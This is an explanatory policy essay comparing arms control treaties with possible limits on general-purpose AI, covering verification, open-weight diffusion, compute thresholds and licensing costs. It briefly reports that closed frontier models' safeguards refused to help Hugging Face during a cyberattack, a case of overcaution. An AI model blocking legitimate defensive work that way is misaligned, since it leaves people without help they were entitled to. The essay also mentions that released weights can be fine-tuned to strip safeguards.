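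The cluster munition treaty also made it harder for producers to raise money. About a dozen countries have laws against investing in companies that make the weapons, and many banks and pension funds avoid them voluntarily. Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop, although the United States had never joined the treaty. The company blamed falling orders and difficulty getting export approval. Investor pressure may also have contributed, since cluster bombs were a small part of Textron's yearly revenue of almost $14 billion. A state-owned factory that sells only to its own army doesn't face this pressure because it has no such investors.

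### When limits reduced investment

The cases differ most in how easily outsiders could see the weapon and what governments could buy instead:

| Limit | Visible to outsiders | International inspectors | Main substitute | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Yes | No | Underground tests | Moved underground |
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes | No | Cruisers | Fell, with part moving to cruisers |
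| Missile launchers, 1972 | Yes | No | More warheads per missile | Moved to MIRVs |
| Missile defenses, 1972 | Yes | No | None as close | Fell |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely | No | Nuclear weapons | Rose in the Soviet Union |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Partly | Yes | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Production ended in most countries |

Inspectors matter most when outsiders can't see the weapon. Under SALT I, each side could count the other's silos from space. New START added inspections and more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements. Russia stopped cooperating with both during the war in Ukraine, but the State Department still estimated that Russia hadn't significantly exceeded the treaty's limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Intelligence agencies could probably have spotted a large buildup of missiles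 and bombers without visiting the bases, but they had no comparable way to count Soviet anthrax.

A treaty that limits the wrong thing saves little money, even if everyone can see what it limits. The launchers limited by SALT I were easy to see, but one missile with three warheads could largely replace three single-warhead missiles at a lower cost. Limits on battleships saved more money because a cruiser was a poor replacement for a battleship.

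Domestic bargaining over a treaty can use up any remaining savings. In the American cases, the spending promised to win support for a treaty also tended to continue after the treaty failed or expired. Stockpile Stewardship continued after the Senate rejected the test ban, and the modernization programs have outlasted New START. A treaty can expire on a fixed date, but laboratories, factories and the politicians who represent them have a continuing interest in the spending.

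A weapon's military value may matter more than any of these conditions, and it makes the effect of treaties easy to exaggerate. Governments are most willing to limit weapons they no longer want. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers before SALT I, given up biological weapons before the 1972 convention, and stopped producing chemical weapons before the 1993 convention. An analyst who compared spending before and after each signing would credit the treaty with some decisions the government had already made.

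A weapon's military value can also rise again. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, countries bordering Russia began to see mines as a cheap way to slow an invading army. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since left the landmine treaty, and some plan to make or buy mines again.

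## Why general-purpose AI differs from weapons

Battleships and missile silos were easy to count partly because little in civilian life looks like them. A data center that trains a model for an army looks the same from outside as one that trains a model for hospitals. Governments that wanted to limit military AI would therefore have to find out what each other's data centers are used for.

### Two measures of a dual-use technology

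In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed two measures of how hard it is to limit a technology with both military and civilian uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely, and if integration is high, they may then also learn about other weapons and trade secrets.

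Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Governments still accepted inspectors, because an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | High | High | Limits without inspectors |
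| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | High | Low | Limits that satellites could check |
| Nuclear materials | Low | Low | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | Low | Low in armies, high in industry | Ban with inspections that protect trade secrets |
| Biotechnology since the 1950s | Low | High | Ban without inspections |
| General-purpose AI | Low | High and rising | No agreement |

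Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Satellites fell into this category in the 1970s because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons.

They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, but the evidence is fairly weak. Only five of their cases fell in the zone, and they left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, a category that includes much of military AI. A technology's military uses can also become easier to distinguish from its civilian ones. In 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles could be told apart from the space rockets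 because only the missiles were in silos.

### From training to deployment

Distinguishability also varies over the life of a single AI model. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines this for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular tasks.

A model's training data and algorithms reveal almost nothing about its purpose, because civilian and military projects use the same text and methods. Computing power is easier to track, because a large training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites and sensors might detect. But those signals don't show who will use the model.

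The data used for fine-tuning, the further training that specializes a model, reveals more about its intended use. A collection of satellite pictures of missile launchers, for example, suggests a military customer. But fine-tuning is cheap, and a government could do it after inspectors have left. If a model cost $1 billion to train and $5 million to adapt for military planning, a government that had promised to build only civilian models could break its promise for an extra 0.5 percent of the training cost.

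Tests can show what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. Hickey therefore suggests that governments test each other's models, much as the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory. The results would show how capable a model is but not its purpose, since long-term planning is useful to both a retailer and a general. Armed forces also test their own systems in secret.

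Deployment is easiest to interpret when the model controls specialized hardware. A defense system whose interceptors can reach only short- and medium-range missiles can't stop long-range ones, however good its software is. Military planning and weapons research are harder to recognize, because they can use the same models and servers as office work. Hickey concludes that limiting weapons platforms would be more practical for governments than limiting the models themselves.

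### Who pays for the capability

Civilian customers pay for most frontier AI, so investment in it is much less sensitive to military limits than investment in earlier technologies was. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, received up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military and NASA, while Anthropic receives less than 1 percent of its revenue from government contracts.

Suppose a treaty ended all such sales. Under the earlier revenue curve, the most profitable K would fall by about 2 percent for a developer that lost 1 percent of its revenue at every level of spending, and by more than 99 percent for one that lost 95 percent.

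A ban on military use would therefore leave most of the incentive to invest, but it would also leave a model that an army could quickly adapt. A limit on development would prevent that but cause a much larger economic loss. Unlike the loss from scrapping a battleship, most of it would fall on civilians. If a law held K at $50 billion instead of $100 billion, revenue on the same curve would fall from $200 billion to $141 billion. With 1 percent of sales going to the government, about $58 billion of the $59 billion loss would be civilian. Customers would lose even more than that, since many would have paid more than the market price.

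Even a narrow limit on AI hacking skills would hinder legitimate civilian work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model developed them from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Criminals could use this skill to break into computers, but browser makers could also use it to decide which fixes are urgent.

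Restrictions can also deny defenders help when they most need it. During a cyberattack, the AI company Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The company used an open-weight GLM model instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the objection that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

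A license could give vetted defenders access to a model and keep attackers out. Suppose a year of unrestricted access is worth $1 billion to defenders but causes $600 million of extra damage, for a net gain of $400 million. A license that excluded all attackers and reached the defenders who account for 60 percent of the benefit would raise the net gain to $600 million. A ban on the capability would reduce the net gain to zero. But if an open-weight model with the same capability appeared after six months, the license would add only $100 million that year over unrestricted access, instead of $200 million.

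### How a capability spreads

AI capabilities often begin to spread through publication. Researchers have published the basic design of language models, the main training methods and the rules for predicting how performance grows with computing power. Leading developers keep their newest improvements secret, but rivals can still learn what is possible from a released product.

Training a model to a given level of capability takes less computation over time. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126 on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI and took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146 and took about 4.2 × 10^24, a fifth as many.

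A developer can also learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. American developers try to block this by watching for suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that ranked close behind the best American ones, so blocking distillation might not slow the strongest Chinese laboratories much.

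Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning and keep it forever. The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Theft can skip all of these steps. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. The thief would still need many chips to serve customers and a skilled team to build the next model. Requiring a license before release would not prevent the theft of an unreleased model, but a duty to protect weights might. That duty could also raise the return on capability investment by keeping a rival from getting the model for free.

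### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first public closed model to reach the same score. By this method, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows daily until a better open model appears.

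Open models can trail closed ones by more in dangerous skills than general scores suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow hacking tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, rated GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models. The 2026 analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones, perhaps because developers can train on public questions.

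| What the tests measured | Date of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo, the best American open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
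| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |

All of these figures compare released models. Developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

The gap may also grow soon. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that it could reach nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defenses against distillation. Some developers are also choosing to release less. @IT reports that Meta moved from open models to a closed one, and that developers generally wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

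### Less time to earn the money back

Diffusion makes any delay from licensing more expensive, because the developer has less time before a cheap substitute arrives. Take the earlier model that earns $1 billion a month while it leads and $200 million a month afterwards, over 18 months in total. Suppose that the lead ends when an open-weight model catches up, and that a license requires a two-month review:

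| Open model catches up after | Revenue without review | Revenue with review | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $8.4 billion | $6.4 billion | 24% |
| Three months | $6 billion | $4 billion | 33% |

If the model cost $5 billion, the review would turn a $1 billion profit into a $1 billion loss in the three-month case. The loss would be smaller if the open model's developer was waiting to learn from the licensed model, because the review would then delay both models.

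Cheap substitutes are already attracting customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and cost up to 50 times less. On OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026, according to @IT.

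Open models haven't yet stopped the leading developers from earning money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, even though open models were only months behind. Most of its sales come from its newest models, which face the least competition from cheap substitutes.

### A threshold that stays still

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training becomes more efficient. GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it, although DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, but it scored only one point more.

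Suppose the compute needed for an ability falls by two-thirds every year. A dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and less than 4 × 10^24 in three. A government could lower its compute threshold every year to keep up, but it would then have to supervise many more developers, including some that could not easily afford the heavier duties.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why lawmakers based their thresholds on compute. Chips were scarce and more compute predictably produced better models, so regulators could find the few companies that mattered and leave everyone else alone. Caputo warned that this would break down if larger training runs stopped producing better models. Pretraining has instead improved quickly, but cheaper training has nevertheless weakened the thresholds. They still help to find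 the biggest spenders, though even some of Anthropic's most advanced models now fall below 10^26 operations.

### Could anyone verify a limit on development?

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former senior official in the US Energy Department, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that controls on developing AI will fail for three reasons.

The first difference is verification. Making a nuclear bomb takes large plants and rare materials, which leave traces that satellites and air samples can detect. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and a government preparing an attack might reveal its plans by vaccinating its own population. Koonin argues that AI leaves no comparable trace, because its methods are public, its chips are for sale and its models are files.

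Koonin also expects any agreement to fail because of national self-interest. Countries tend to keep promises when doing so requires little sacrifice, but a country that gave up a lead in AI could lose both money and military power. Authoritarian states could also cheat in secret while democracies complied openly. Finally, doctors, farmers and software developers would oppose a lasting limit because they benefit from AI, whereas few voters had a comparable stake in nuclear weapons.

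The case for verification is stronger at the frontier than Koonin allows. Koonin's example of a project that nobody could detect is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. Frontier models are often much larger. The table below assumes that training lasts 90 days and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling:

| Training run | Operations | Chips | Power |
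|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1,350 | 2 megawatts |
| A model at the American laws' threshold | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 225 megawatts |

A two-megawatt computer room could be in almost any city, but a 225-megawatt site uses about as much power as 190,000 American homes and would be very hard to hide. Few companies could pay for one. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Governments can also monitor the chip supply, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

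Current evidence partly supports both sides. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, so physical limits do slow developers. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is still only about three months behind the best public closed model. Chip controls seem able to delay a rival by months, but there is little evidence that they can delay one by years.

Finding a data center is also easier than learning what happens inside it. An American official made the same point about nuclear plants in 1967, and inspections solved the problem there. Inspections are harder to accept for AI because it is integrated into so much civilian and military activity that an inspector might see customers' data, trade secrets and military work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that inspectors would lack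 a good instrument. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but no equally reliable measurement can yet show whether a model is dangerous.

Governments could avoid having to judge the purpose of each training run by limiting all large ones, civilian or military. Inspectors would then only have to tell training apart from serving customers. Hickey notes that chips designed for running models may become distinguishable from training chips, which would make this easier. Reinforcement learning would make it harder, because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks. A limit on all large runs would also give up more civilian benefits than a narrower one, so it would meet the political resistance that Koonin predicts.

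Recent events mostly support Koonin's argument about self-interest. Both Trump and China rejected the slowdown that developers proposed in September. Export controls don't need the rival's consent, but they do need suppliers to keep cooperating, and the United States itself has licensed some chip sales to China. Koonin's warning that developers might move abroad to escape supervision has less support, since none is known to have moved its main laboratory for that reason.

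Koonin would instead require developers to disclose safety information to the government, strengthen defenses, and seek narrow international agreements, such as one against using AI to design biological weapons. That agreement would be hard to enforce by restricting models, because designing a vaccine takes much of the same knowledge. Screening DNA orders, which Koonin also recommends, avoids this problem because it checks whether the ordered DNA is dangerous.

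### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from weapons | Frontier training | Released open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can count what a treaty limits | Partly: chips and data centers | No |
| Limits push activity toward whatever they leave out | Yes | Yes |
| Denying supplies can delay a rival | Yes, probably by months | Hardly |
| Inspectors can confirm that a stockpile is gone | No | No |
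| Investment collapses when governments stop buying | No | No |

The naval treaties are the most useful precedent for frontier training. A few parties own large, expensive sites that others can find, and each might accept a limit that also binds its rivals. The treaties' main weakness would also carry over, because developers could move money from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as navies moved theirs to cruisers. The parties would also have to agree quickly. The SALT I talks took about two and a half years, enough time for a developer that trains a new model every six months to finish five.

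For open-weight models, the history of encryption is a better guide than most arms treaties, because foreigners can keep using software that one government restricts. If American law blocked open releases, American companies could switch to Chinese models unless the law restricted those too. The Next Web reports that the voluntary US framework for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open models. Governments still have some influence over what people do with these models, especially where an attacker needs something physical such as DNA. They can also give defenders early access to a closed model, so that hospitals and software companies can fix their security weaknesses before an open model catches up.

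Chemical disarmament offers little guidance for regulating frontier training or open models. Inspectors could weigh a declared stock of nerve agent and watch workers destroy it. If they watched a company delete a model, they couldn't know how many copies remained.
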